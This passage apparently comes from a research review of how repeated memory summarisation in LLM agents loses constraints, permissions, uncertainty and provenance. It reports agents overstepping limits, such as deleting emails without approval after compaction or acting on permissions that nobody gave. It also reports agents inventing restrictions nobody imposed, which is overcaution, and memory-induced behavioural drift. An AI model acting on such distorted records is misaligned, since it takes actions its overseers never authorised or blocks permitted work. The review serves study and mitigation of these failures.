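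The length of the context doesn't explain the damage, since padding a prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. With a damaged memory, an automatically optimised prompt raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, partly because it included instructions to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

### Which part of the update does the damage

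Streamed consolidation can lose information when the model first turns a solution into a lesson, when old lessons bias how it writes new ones, or when it edits existing lessons. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and change as it worked through 400 solved examples, one at a time. They then tested it on unseen puzzles of the same types:

| How the model updated its store | Puzzles solved (%) |
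|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Added, deleted and rewrote lessons | 43.2 |
| Only added lessons, with old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never rewrote them | 64.0 |
| Only added lessons, with old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Kept the correct solutions unchanged | 76.6 |

Banning both rewriting and deletion gained 7 points, and also hiding the old lessons from the model gained another 20, so the figures don't clearly support the researchers' claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. A model that can see its earlier lessons may fit new solutions to them, so one early mistake can influence hundreds of later entries, and further writing won't average such errors out.

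Hiding old lessons isn't a practical fix, because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see. When it updated after every eight examples, hiding them no longer helped, and the store grew to nearly five times as many entries and eventually overran the context window. Even the best variant in the table scored about 7 points below the unchanged solutions. That variant couldn't see earlier lessons and never edited anything, so the remaining loss probably came from writing the lessons in the first place.

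### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow input

The lessons went wrong in three ways, one of which was wrong grouping. The puzzles came in six types, and a model allowed to keep raw solutions eventually stored examples of all six, though this took 568 examples. When it had to consolidate after every eight examples, it routinely merged solutions from different types into one lesson. The operations agent would make the same mistake if it combined "delete old logs" and "restart billing" into a single rule for routine maintenance.

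Each consolidation also removed some of the conditions under which a lesson applied, widening the lesson as described earlier. In simulated household tasks, lessons about moving an object misled the agent on a similar job that also required cleaning it. In a series of 15 science tasks, an agent that kept adding to one store collected overgeneral lessons about five times as fast, and useless ones about 20 times as fast, as an agent that started a new store for each task. These ratios are approximate because a language model labelled the lessons, but the agent with the single store also had a total score 203 points lower.

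Narrow input caused the opposite problem. After seeing many examples of one type, the model could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. If the operations agent spent a month cleaning the same server, its general method for finding old logs could shrink to a list of that server's folders.

A single bad entry can affect an agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues deleted one stored routine from an agent using a simulated online shop, and the agent's success rate rose. The routine had made the agent more likely to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought something.

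### Agents that manage their own memory

Forced updates might make consolidation look worse than it is, so Zhang and colleagues also gave a general-purpose coding agent full control over its memory. It could inspect, revise and delete anything. They tested it on 50 puzzles as it worked through 400 examples, with these results in per cent:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
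| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then declined. The paper describes every model as falling to or below its no-memory level, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above its own. Of the other three, one ended at its no-memory level and two solved five fewer puzzles each than they had without memory.

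The fall from the best score is weaker evidence than the comparison with no memory. The researchers picked the best of several checkpoints after seeing the results, so the final score could never be higher than the best, and chance alone would produce some decline. The same problem affects their test of seven published memory systems, all of which declined from their peak in at least one setting.

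### When a whole record collapses

The loss can also be sudden. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday applications such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a memory method in which the model rewrites its entire store of strategies at each step. At step 60 the store held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the store into 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any stored strategies.

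In a single rewrite, the agent lost over 99% of the text in its record, and its score fell from 3 points above the baseline to nearly 7 below. This collapse came after 60 uneventful updates, so a low average loss per rewrite can be misleading. Because this is one selected case, we can't tell from it how often such collapses happen.

The proposed fix, ACE, stores separate short entries and makes small edits to them. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. One component attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third proposes a few new entries. An ordinary program, not a language model, merges these into the store, and a later step removes near-duplicates. A bad update can therefore damage a few entries but can't replace the whole store with a short paragraph.

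ACE improved average results on agent tasks by 10.6% over strong competing methods. But its small edits don't prevent the agent from storing bad lessons. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested ACE over a longer stream on AppWorld, its score fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini, the largest drop of the seven systems, and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5. The entries may have stayed intact while their overall quality declined.

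### How a fact slid off the end of a summary

A fact can also disappear because of its position. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulated assistants that remember a user over 50 sessions. In session 4 of one history, the user mentioned being loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence and never brought it up again. After every session, the assistant, built on GPT-6 Luna, rewrote its whole summary, which was limited to about 2% of the history's length. If a rewrite was more than 10% over the limit, the model tried once more, and then a program cut any excess from the end.

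After session 8, the user's favourite cosmetics brand appeared at word 136 of the 340-word summary (40% of the way through). As the summary grew, the brand moved back, reaching word 1,164 of 1,255 (93%) by session 30. Over the next five sessions, every rewrite was still too long after a second attempt, so the program cut between 159 and 630 words each time. By session 35 the brand was gone. When asked for it, the assistant replied "Not specified", and at session 45 it named a different brand.

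The model had kept this fact through about 25 rewrites, and it had instructions to preserve every named product. The length limit removed the line regardless of its content. Even a neutral limit like this can produce a consistent loss. If the operations agent always listed permissions last, the same rule would keep cutting them from its summary.

Another assistant, given the same history but built on the older GPT-4o-mini, kept separate notes and lost the brand in a different way. It first recorded the brand, VelvetEssence, as a shop. From session 12 it answered with a brand that a neighbour used, although the original note was still there. After session 24, one update deleted 86 notes and left five. Keeping separate notes therefore doesn't prevent a sudden, large loss if the model can delete any number of them at once.

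### Does error grow faster than the number of rewrites?

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, predict that it does. They use rate-distortion theory, which studies how much accuracy a system must give up to fit a size limit. Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question $Q$, $H(Y \mid Q)$ the uncertainty about that answer in bits, $B$ the size of the record in bits and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the number of possible answers. When the record is too small for the question, the probability of error is at least

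$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

With 1,024 equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 10 bits, so an answer based on a record limited to 4 bits would be wrong at least $(10 - 4 - 1)/10 = 50\%$ of the time. The formula doesn't include the number of rewrites, so the claim that losses grow faster than in proportion to that number is an additional conjecture. In a simple model where each rewrite independently loses 10% of the remaining facts, losses grow more slowly than that, from 10% after one rewrite to 19% after two and 65% after ten.

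Colaco and Lahjouji tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, which read a long document containing 12 facts, one chunk at a time. One version repeatedly replaced its working memory with a summary. The other kept every chunk in an archive and retrieved the relevant ones when asked. As predicted, the archive version recalled about 95% of the facts however often compaction took place. The summarising version recalled 33% to 56%, and did worst when it summarised most often.

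These results support the archive but not the prediction that error grows more than in proportion to the number of rewrites. The summarising version's error was never below 44%, so under that prediction, doubling the number of rewrites would have taken it above 88%. It never exceeded 67%. Error that starts this high also has little room to accelerate, because it can't exceed 100%. Testing the prediction would require a model that loses very little in its first few rewrites.

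It is more plausible that errors grow faster when one causes others. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models kept a running account, working at each step from a compressed version of the previous memory. With a Llama model, one wrong subtotal planted at the start made an average of 7.3 out of 8 steps wrong, and a correction at the end repaired little. Without the planted error, there were no mistakes in the same chain. So repeated compression doesn't necessarily create errors in a simple task, but it can stop the agent from fixing one, because the agent no longer has the source it would need.

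### Comparing the remedies

Keeping separate logs of past runs has the best support. In repeated tests on ALFWorld's household tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 52% of the time without memory, 91% with all the logs in its context, and 57% to 75% with three systems that condense the same experience. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower with all the logs (66%) than with no memory (68%) or with ACE, a system that condenses experience (74%).

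Raw records have a cost when facts change, because the old version stays in the store. Zhu, Ro and colleagues measured how many facts had disappeared from memory by session 50, and how often the assistant answered a question about a changed fact with the wrong version. The percentages for two recent models were:

| Memory | GPT-6 Luna: facts missing | GPT-6 Luna: wrong version | Claude Haiku 5.5: facts missing | Claude Haiku 5.5: wrong version |
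|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation, searched by similarity | 0 | 54 | 0 | 56 |
| Separate notes, edited by the model | 9 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| One summary, rewritten each session | 56 | 13 | 60 | 35 |
| Summary of older sessions plus the latest in full | 97 | 4 | 88 | 13 |

Separate notes did well on both measures. However, they had no word limit, while both kinds of summary did, so local editing may not fully explain the result. Performance also depends on the model that edits the notes. With GPT-4o-mini, 76% of the facts went missing, including any that the model never wrote down.

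If the administrator withdraws the operations agent's 3 March permission in June, a raw store would contain both the permission and the withdrawal, but a search for "delete logs" might return only the permission. An agent that edits its notes would probably replace the permission, but it would need the transcript to discover a mistake in the replacement.

The evidence for making consolidation optional is weaker. *Useful Memories Become Faulty* reports in its abstract that agents free to keep raw solutions were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate, but the ten-run repeat doesn't show this. Agents that could choose scored higher than forced agents when both updated after every example (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower when they updated after every eight (39.8% against 47.8%) or every 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). Waiting for 32 examples helped both groups, probably because a model that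 sees more examples at once can group them better.

When an agent can't keep everything, rewriting its notes is clearly better than letting a size limit discard material unread. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a strict size limit recalled 76% of what it was asked when it rewrote its notes and 14% when it didn't. Keeping an archive outside the context window avoids having to rewrite or discard material, but only if the agent consults it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that saving the full context to disk before each summary didn't consistently beat ordinary summaries. In those coding tasks, the agent could already recover its progress from its own files, although rules given only in the conversation could still disappear.

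Transcripts can also be used to repair an agent's notes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a bad note doesn't remove later notes that the agent derived from it. Rebuilding every note from the transcripts would remove those later notes too, though some transcripts would still show the agent acting on the bad note. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that regenerates its notes from the original work record whenever their format changes. Its author admits having no evidence that this works better than gradual rewriting.

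The operations agent could combine these remedies by editing its notes one at a time, linking each permission to the conversation in which the administrator gave it, and opening that conversation before deleting anything. It would also have to search for later messages on the subject, because the 3 March transcript doesn't include the administrator's June change to the rule.

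## What rewriting drops first and where the text settles

Losing detail makes an agent's record less accurate, but it doesn't by itself push the agent in any direction. It can do so if some kinds of content disappear faster than others. Suppose a note holds a permission and a limit on that permission. Let $r_p$ be the probability that the permission survives one rewrite, and $r_c$ the probability that the limit survives as well, given that the permission does. After $n$ rewrites,

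$$P(\text{both survive}) = r_p^n\, r_c^n \qquad P(\text{limit lost}) = r_p^n(1 - r_c^n) \qquad P(\text{permission lost}) = 1 - r_p^n$$

For ten rewrites, two invented cases give these percentages:

| Chance of surviving each rewrite | Both survive | Only the limit lost | Permission lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission 95%, limit 95% | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| Permission 98%, limit 90% | 28 | 53 | 18 |

An agent that has lost the permission wastes some time asking the administrator again, while one that has lost only the limit may delete logs on the live server. If the permission and the limit are equally likely to be lost, needless asking is the more common mistake, so the operations agent would become more cautious overall. It would become bolder only if it lost limits more often than permissions.

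The next table illustrates that second case with a slightly fuller version of the 3 March note. The wording and the order of the losses are invented.

| Rewrite | Note | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | On 3 March the database administrator said I may delete old logs on the test server without asking. Unclear whether this covers audit logs. | |
| First | On 3 March the database administrator said I may delete old logs on the test server without asking. | The doubt |
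| Second | May delete old logs on the test server without asking. | Source and date |
| Third | May delete old logs without asking. | The limit |
| Fourth | Routine clean-up doesn't need approval. | The kind of action |

Each version is a passable summary of the one before and keeps the part that saves the agent work. By the fourth version, the record contains a general permission that nobody gave.

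### How many instructions survive a summary

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "side constraints", their term for instructions that restrict how an agent does a job without changing the job itself. In their first experiment, an agent built on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model replaced it with a summary. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

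In 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before the summary, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction straight after the summary, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, so losing the instruction explains much of the harm but not all of it. In one session the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam, which repeating the instruction might not undo.

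ConPACT, the larger test by Wang and colleagues, places 15 constraints in long histories of chat, tool use and online research. In the standard version, the constraint appears once, in the first user message, with about 100,000 tokens after it. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and another model answered a two-option question that tested whether it would comply. The table gives percentages averaged over several methods of shortening the history. The last column shows results for a remedy in which a small model reads only the user's messages, copies any constraints into a separate list, and adds the list to the finished summary.

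| Setting | Constraints in the summary | Constraints in the separate list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

(In the paper's abstract, the average share of constraints that survive is 17%, higher than any of these figures.) The agents with only a summary did little better than guessing, which would produce 50% compliance.

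These survival rates are probably lower than an ordinary user would see. Two of the averaged methods can hardly succeed, because one keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes words without considering what they mean for later work. The chat histories also stitch together about 128 separate conversations, and a model could reasonably treat an instruction from the first as out of date by the last. But stitching can't explain the loss in the research histories, each of which is a single continuous run. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in real software tasks.

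Among the constraints, preferences tended to survive best, while rules about how to reach an answer or an action survived least with every method. For the operations agent, "check that the backup has finished before deploying" would be such a rule. Constraints near the end of the history usually survived better than those near the start, and emphasis also helped. With one summarising prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded constraints in the tool-use histories and 22.0% of those introduced as important.

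A summary is selective because the model writes it before knowing what the rest of the session will involve. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as "a prediction about the session's future needs". A prohibition that the agent has obeyed all along is easy to leave out because, unlike a half-finished job, it leaves no work for the next step to continue.

This explanation is plausible but not established, because ConPACT didn't measure how many ordinary facts of the same length survived. A fact mentioned once at the start of 100,000 tokens might disappear just as often. It is clearer that models usually leave out an instruction like "don't delete" rather than turn it into "delete". In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, a model checked 269 constraints from real coding sessions against the next summary and found that only three had been contradicted. When an instruction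 is left out, the agent goes back to whatever it would do without it.

The separate list avoids the problem by keeping constraints out of the text that the model condenses. Telling the summarising model to preserve constraints worked less well: even when it was told to, survival in the chat histories was below 40%. The user never withdrew a constraint in any of the test conditions, so the results don't show whether the list would keep enforcing rules that no longer apply.

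### Keeping a claim and losing its source

A model can also keep a claim but drop the information that limits its use. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. For example, the note "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user or from an outside document. If the note doesn't record which, the agent may update the user's profile based on a report the user never confirmed.

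The study used 50 customer-service histories, each rewritten as seven pairs. In each pair, a claim came from the user in one version and from an unconfirmed source in the other, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. A later task required the claim, and acting on it was right if it came from the user but forbidden if it came from the unconfirmed source. Seven models condensed all 350 pairs under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems.

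In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model gave at least some unconfirmed claims more authority than their source allowed. The remaining combination kept none of those claims at all. The results in per cent, averaged over the models, were:

| Instructions for writing notes | Unconfirmed claims kept | Unconfirmed claims given too much authority | User's own claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven sets | 26.0 | 17.8 | 61.5 |
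| Keep the marked claim | 83.5 | 55.8 | 98.2 |
| Keep the marked claim and its source | 82.5 | 9.9 | 98.6 |

Models used the source of a claim when deciding whether to store it, since they kept the user's own claims more than twice as often as unconfirmed ones. But when they kept an unconfirmed claim, they lost its limits about two times in three (17.8 out of 26.0). Asking for the source removed more than four fifths of the errors, which suggests that the instructions contribute at least as much to the problem as the models do, although Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the models. However, the researchers had pointed out the claim that those notes were about, and nobody points out the important claims to an agent at work.

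In a second test, the researchers supplied the notes and recorded what the models did with them. When the note didn't mention the source, models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%, so the history behind the note made no difference. Stating the source in words lowered forbidden actions only to 40.5%. An explicit label for the claim's authority lowered them to 5.8%. Using both lowered them to 2.7%, while permitted actions rose slightly to 53.9%.

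The labels also worked when a program assigned them. A model identified the message that a stored claim came from, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. Across all 350 pairs, forbidden actions fell from 59 to none, and completed permitted tasks went from 139 to 140. The rule is crude because it treats everything a tool returns as unconfirmed. If the administrator approved a deletion through a ticket system, the operations agent would have to ask again. The label also records who said something but not which server they meant. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes finer labels, with separate entries for what a claim binds, how much its source can establish and whom that authority covers.

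This benchmark can't fully establish the direction of the error, because it counted claims that gained authority but not claims that lost it. For the user's own claims, it recorded only whether they survived, so it would have missed a model that stored a user's firm decision as a suggestion.

### Doubts that turn into facts

In the illustration, the doubt about audit logs disappeared first. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined summaries from 15 failed runs and found definite language about uncertain matters in ten of them. One summary identified a television series as the one that "matches the criteria", then stated that there was no evidence for one of the criteria. The paper did not compare these summaries with those from successful runs, which may have been just as overconfident.

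A larger experiment in the same paper gives some idea of the consequences. Agents worked on 128 hard research questions, twice each, and periodically cleared their history. The percentages were:

| Kept after each clearing | Answered before the step limit | Correct among these early answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 29.3 | 56.0 | 25.0 |
| A summary | 63.7 | 37.4 | 27.7 |
| The latest six turns | 30.9 | 61.0 | 29.3 |
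| A summary and the latest six turns | 30.8 | 63.3 | 28.1 |

Agents with only a summary answered early more than twice as often as agents with no history, and their early answers were less accurate. This fits the idea that summaries make agents overconfident. But agents that answer more questions early will also answer harder ones early, which lowers their early accuracy even without overconfidence, and the summary-only agents' overall score was no worse. Six turns of the original history were enough to remove the effect.

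Medicine provides better evidence that rewriting removes doubt. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents or rewrite them for patients. The documents contained 9,184 marked expressions such as "possible pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia". Of the findings that appeared in the handoff summaries, 38–42% had lost their original qualifier and become definite statements, while about 2% had become more hedged. Instructing the models to preserve uncertainty lowered the share that became definite to 24–29%.

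The choice of documents exaggerates the directional error that a ratio of about twenty to one suggests. The benchmark has no category for plain statements that a condition is present, so it doesn't count the times a model added doubt to one. About a third of the marked expressions were firm denials, which the overall figures combine with real doubts. The imbalance is probably still large. When Du and colleagues asked one of the models directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time, so misinterpreting such phrases explains little of the loss.

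The operations agent's note that "the restart may have failed because of the network" would tend to become "the restart failed because of the network". That makes the agent overconfident about whatever it already suspected, whether that suspicion is a reason to act or to hold back.

### Restrictions that nobody imposed

If rewriting only ever removed limits, agents would drift towards doing more without asking. Two studies found errors in the other direction as well.

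In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open-weight models office and coding tasks with an exact list of what they were allowed to do. Partway through, each agent wrote a summary for its successor, which saw nothing else of the earlier work. Of 2,138 summaries from two models, 39 contained a restriction that contradicted the list and 15 contained a false permission. These are minimum counts, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

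Many of the invented restrictions seem to have begun before the summary. In 46 of 64 cases from the tasks used to develop the test, the agent had already been wondering whether it needed approval. Chu replaced the system prompt's sentence "Some actions need approval" with one that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, this cut the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for the approvals they needed. A vague warning can therefore make an agent cautious in a way that a later session mistakes for a rule.

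The false permissions were rarer but more dangerous. Of 42 in the main test tasks, 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a remark by someone with no power to approve anything. When the researcher replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. That comparison pools two sets of runs and wasn't planned in advance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

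*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents that created permissions out of their own behaviour. The researchers fed each agent's log of its actions back into its history for three rounds. The model that wrote the memory then produced 171 permission records supported only by the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in a control group that received neutral text. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while legitimate actions fell 14.3 points below the control group. In cybersecurity tasks, the final memories also contained fewer genuine permissions.

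As with overbroad rules, the direction depends partly on the mix of instructions in the record, because losing limits leaves the agent freer while losing permissions makes it ask more. For a limited permission, like the one of 3 March, partial loss is worse than complete loss.

### Fifty rewrites of the same text

Repeated rewriting can also add whatever the model tends to write. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chains of 50 rewrites, which it calls generations. A model received a text written by a person and produced a new version. A fresh session of the same model then received that version with the same instruction, and so on.

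The experiment used 20 starting texts, six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Each combination ran five times. After every generation, software measured the text's toxicity (how likely it was to be rude or disrespectful, from 0 to 1), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

For each model, instruction and property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 generations from the starting value:

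$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

Here $I$ is the intercept and $s$ the slope. If another 50 generations follow the same line, the value after them is $I + s\,x_{50}$. It stops changing when it equals its own prediction, $l = I + s\,l$, so the resting point is

$$l = \frac{I}{1 - s}$$

as long as $s$ lies between −1 and 1. With an intercept of 0.06 and a slope of 0.4, the resting point is $0.06/0.6 = 0.10$. A text that starts at 0.80 reaches 0.38 after 50 generations, 0.21 after 100 and 0.14 after 150. A text that starts at zero rises to 0.06 and then 0.08. Perez and colleagues call the resting point an attractor and define its strength as $1 - s$, which is 0.6 in this example.

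This pull could be easy to miss in a single rewrite. If it were equally strong at every step, a slope of 0.4 over 50 generations would mean a slope of $0.4^{1/50} \approx 0.982$ per generation, so each rewrite would close only about 2% of the remaining gap.

The fitted line had a resting point in every combination. The pull was strongest when the model continued the text, weaker when it took inspiration from it, and weakest when it rephrased it. An experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed gave the same result. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, including length, and quickly fell to nearly zero. Models differed in where they settled. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one generation but much more toxic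 after nine, so someone who tested only a single rewrite would have chosen the wrong model.

If the final text had nothing to do with the starting text, the slope would be zero and the attractor would have the maximum strength of 1. A strong attractor may therefore mean only that the starting text no longer affects the result, which is likely when the model writes a continuation in each session. The resting point can also be misleading. With the two Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, and a single average can then fall where few texts end up.

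Repeated rewriting also changes facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate texts into another language and back as many as 100 times. By the end of one chain through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined for dropping a slab on a passing car had become one about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock. Translation through French distorted the texts much less, and tighter prompts and less random output also reduced the distortion.

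These were all small or older models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the points where their texts settled may not apply to current models. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) also criticises the use of telephone games to support claims about human society, because the agents merely paraphrase a message, without a lasting memory that combines it with what they already know. It reran another telephone game, in which the original prompt told 15 agents to pass on a message as accurately as possible. Without that instruction, the meaning drifted faster. The wording of the consolidation prompt may likewise largely determine how far an agent's notes drift.

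### Whether a mild resting point would protect an agent's values

A pull towards what a model usually writes could help. Developers train models to be polite and careful, and fine-tuning appeared to strengthen the pull away from toxic language in the telephone game. Repeated rewriting might turn "the network team ruined the restart" into "the restart failed because of a network problem", which would remove a grievance. If models also tend to write about checking and asking, rewriting could restore caution that a bad note had removed. The restrictions that Chu's agents invented suggest that some models have this tendency, although the system prompt encouraged it.

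This argument is weak because tone and permission are different things. "Routine clean-up doesn't need approval" is polite and would get a low toxicity score. A milder style could even do harm. If "never delete anything on the live server" became "take care with the live server", the agent would lose a prohibition without any rise in toxicity. Emphasis helps constraints survive a summary, so softening the wording may also make the next rewrite more likely to drop the constraint altogether. None of the telephone-game experiments described here tested that last step.

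An experiment could resolve the matter by measuring the breadth of permissions instead of tone, starting chains from notes at every level of the earlier scale, from 0 (narrowest) to 4 (broadest). With a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of 0.6, notes would settle at level 1, and rewriting would narrow permissions that had become too broad. With the same slope and an intercept of 1.8, they would settle at level 3, and narrow permissions would widen into standing rules. Fresh sessions would need to act on the final notes, because agents sometimes ignore limits that a note still contains. Researchers would also need to check that each final note was still about the original permission, since chains that had lost it would also produce a slope near zero.

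## Whether a distorted record changes an agent's values

Suppose that after months of note-taking the operations agent deletes logs on the live server without asking. A sceptic could say that its values haven't changed. It may just have a false belief about its permission, or it may be following the line "no need to ask" in its notes like any other instruction. A human contractor with the same notes might do the same, and nobody would conclude that the contractor had stopped caring about permission.

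People deal with the whole agent, which includes its record as well as the model. If the record led the agent to put speed ahead of permission in every kind of work, month after month, the agent would have a lasting pattern in what it favours, even though the model's weights had not changed. A sceptic can point out that a fresh session with an empty record would bring back the original behaviour, apart from random variation. But this test can't show whether the record had changed the agent's values or only given it a false belief, because erasing the entire record removes both.

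More selective tests can. The three explanations predict different results:

| What has changed | Conduct on unrelated tasks | After someone corrects the fact | After someone deletes the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief about one permission | Same as before | The change ends | The change ends |
| An instruction the agent follows | Different wherever the agent thinks the instruction applies | The change continues until someone withdraws the instruction | The change ends |
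| What the agent favours | Different, and in a consistent direction | The change continues | The change may continue, if other notes also carry it |

Another sign would be the agent writing the change into its description of itself, such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md. This edit could make the change last, but it is weak evidence on its own, because an agent can describe itself one way and act another.

### Reach into unrelated situations

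In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, mentioned earlier, memories also worsened agents' tool settings in unrelated tasks. Each of the study's 105 scenarios combines memories of a user's personal trait, such as impatience or thrift, with a professional task. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose how thoroughly to check a product catalogue before a large merge. The researchers measured the share of important settings that moved to a worse value than in a run without memories. Across eight models, this share was 0.38 to 0.83 with memories of the trait and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories of similar length and format.

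Part of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" in both a memory and a tool's list of options. To remove this overlap, the researchers replaced each scenario's memories with those they had written for another scenario with the same trait. After the swap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

The researchers also compared Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity under an explicit instruction to show a trait with its activity under an instruction to show the opposite, which gave them a direction for each trait. Biased memories shifted the activity in the same direction as the explicit instruction. When the researchers shifted it back, the model again chose the right setting in 49 of the 66 calls where the memories had led it to choose wrongly.

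This fits the sceptic's account, in which the model treats a stored trait as an instruction and applies it too widely. It doesn't prove that account, because a trained preference for haste might use the same internal direction, and the study didn't test a model trained that way. The traits also belonged to the user, so an agent that cut corners may have been making a poor attempt to suit an impatient user. The researchers also refined their scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures measure how susceptible the models are, and ordinary memories would probably cause less drift.

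How a record is presented can also affect how far its influence spreads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about either risky investments or extreme sports, then asked it questions on other subjects. In one version the answers appeared as examples of how an assistant responds, and in the other as documents to consult. The percentages of misaligned answers to 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, medicine or crime were:

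| Subject of the harmful answers | Shown as examples | Shown as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risky investments | 28.6 | 1.1 |
| Extreme sports | 31.4 | 1.4 |

Presenting the same investment advice as a log of the assistant's own past answers had little effect (3.9% on the full set of 64 questions). The rate rose to 52.3% when Liu and colleagues told the model to follow the log's style and decision rule. Several other models showed no difference between examples and documents.

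The experiment is the clearest case here of text on a narrow subject changing behavior on unrelated ones, though it didn't involve agent memory and its harmful advice was much worse than anything in an ordinary maintenance log. It also suggests a risk for memory systems that present past actions as routines to repeat. The operations agent's old clean-ups might influence its other work less if it read them as evidence of what had happened rather than as routines to repeat.

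### Correcting the fact and deleting the note

Suppose the administrator explains that the permission of 3 March covered only the test server, and the agent still deletes logs on the live one. The agent may have failed to use the correction, even though its behavior looks like a change in values. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong despite having all the relevant evidence in its input. Judge models from two families agreed that in 16 of the 36, the model had lost track of the current state. Human annotators tended to find fewer such errors.

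A few violations after a correction are therefore weak evidence of changed values. The test would be stronger if researchers first asked the agent which servers the permission covered and counted only the runs where it answered correctly.

To test the effect of a single note, researchers can run the same task from the same point with and without it. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses such paired runs to find harmful memories. It compares the agent's next actions, not its stated reasons, then checks whether the intervention removed a security violation or made a failing task succeed. It doesn't count cases in which the intervention made things worse. Those cases aren't needed to find harmful notes, but measuring the direction of a note's effect would require counting both improvements and harms.

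Deleting one note leaves in place any notes the agent derived from it, so researchers would have to delete those too before they could conclude anything about values.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tried something similar with an agent's self-description. The agent, built on GPT-4.1-mini, began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that favoured concise, decisive answers. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and chose which of these interactions to store. Finally, Tallam restored the original description and kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's answers to five difficult requests, such as how to handle a suspicious payment:

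| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Match with the current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | From the edited period | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | From the edited period | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that remained after the restoration was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

So memories can outweigh a self-description. But the experiment didn't include an agent that kept its original description while dealing with the same users. Such an agent might have stored the same preferences and also scored 5.4, which would mean the edit made no difference to the score. An agent that gives quick answers because its users asked for them may also only be following their wishes.

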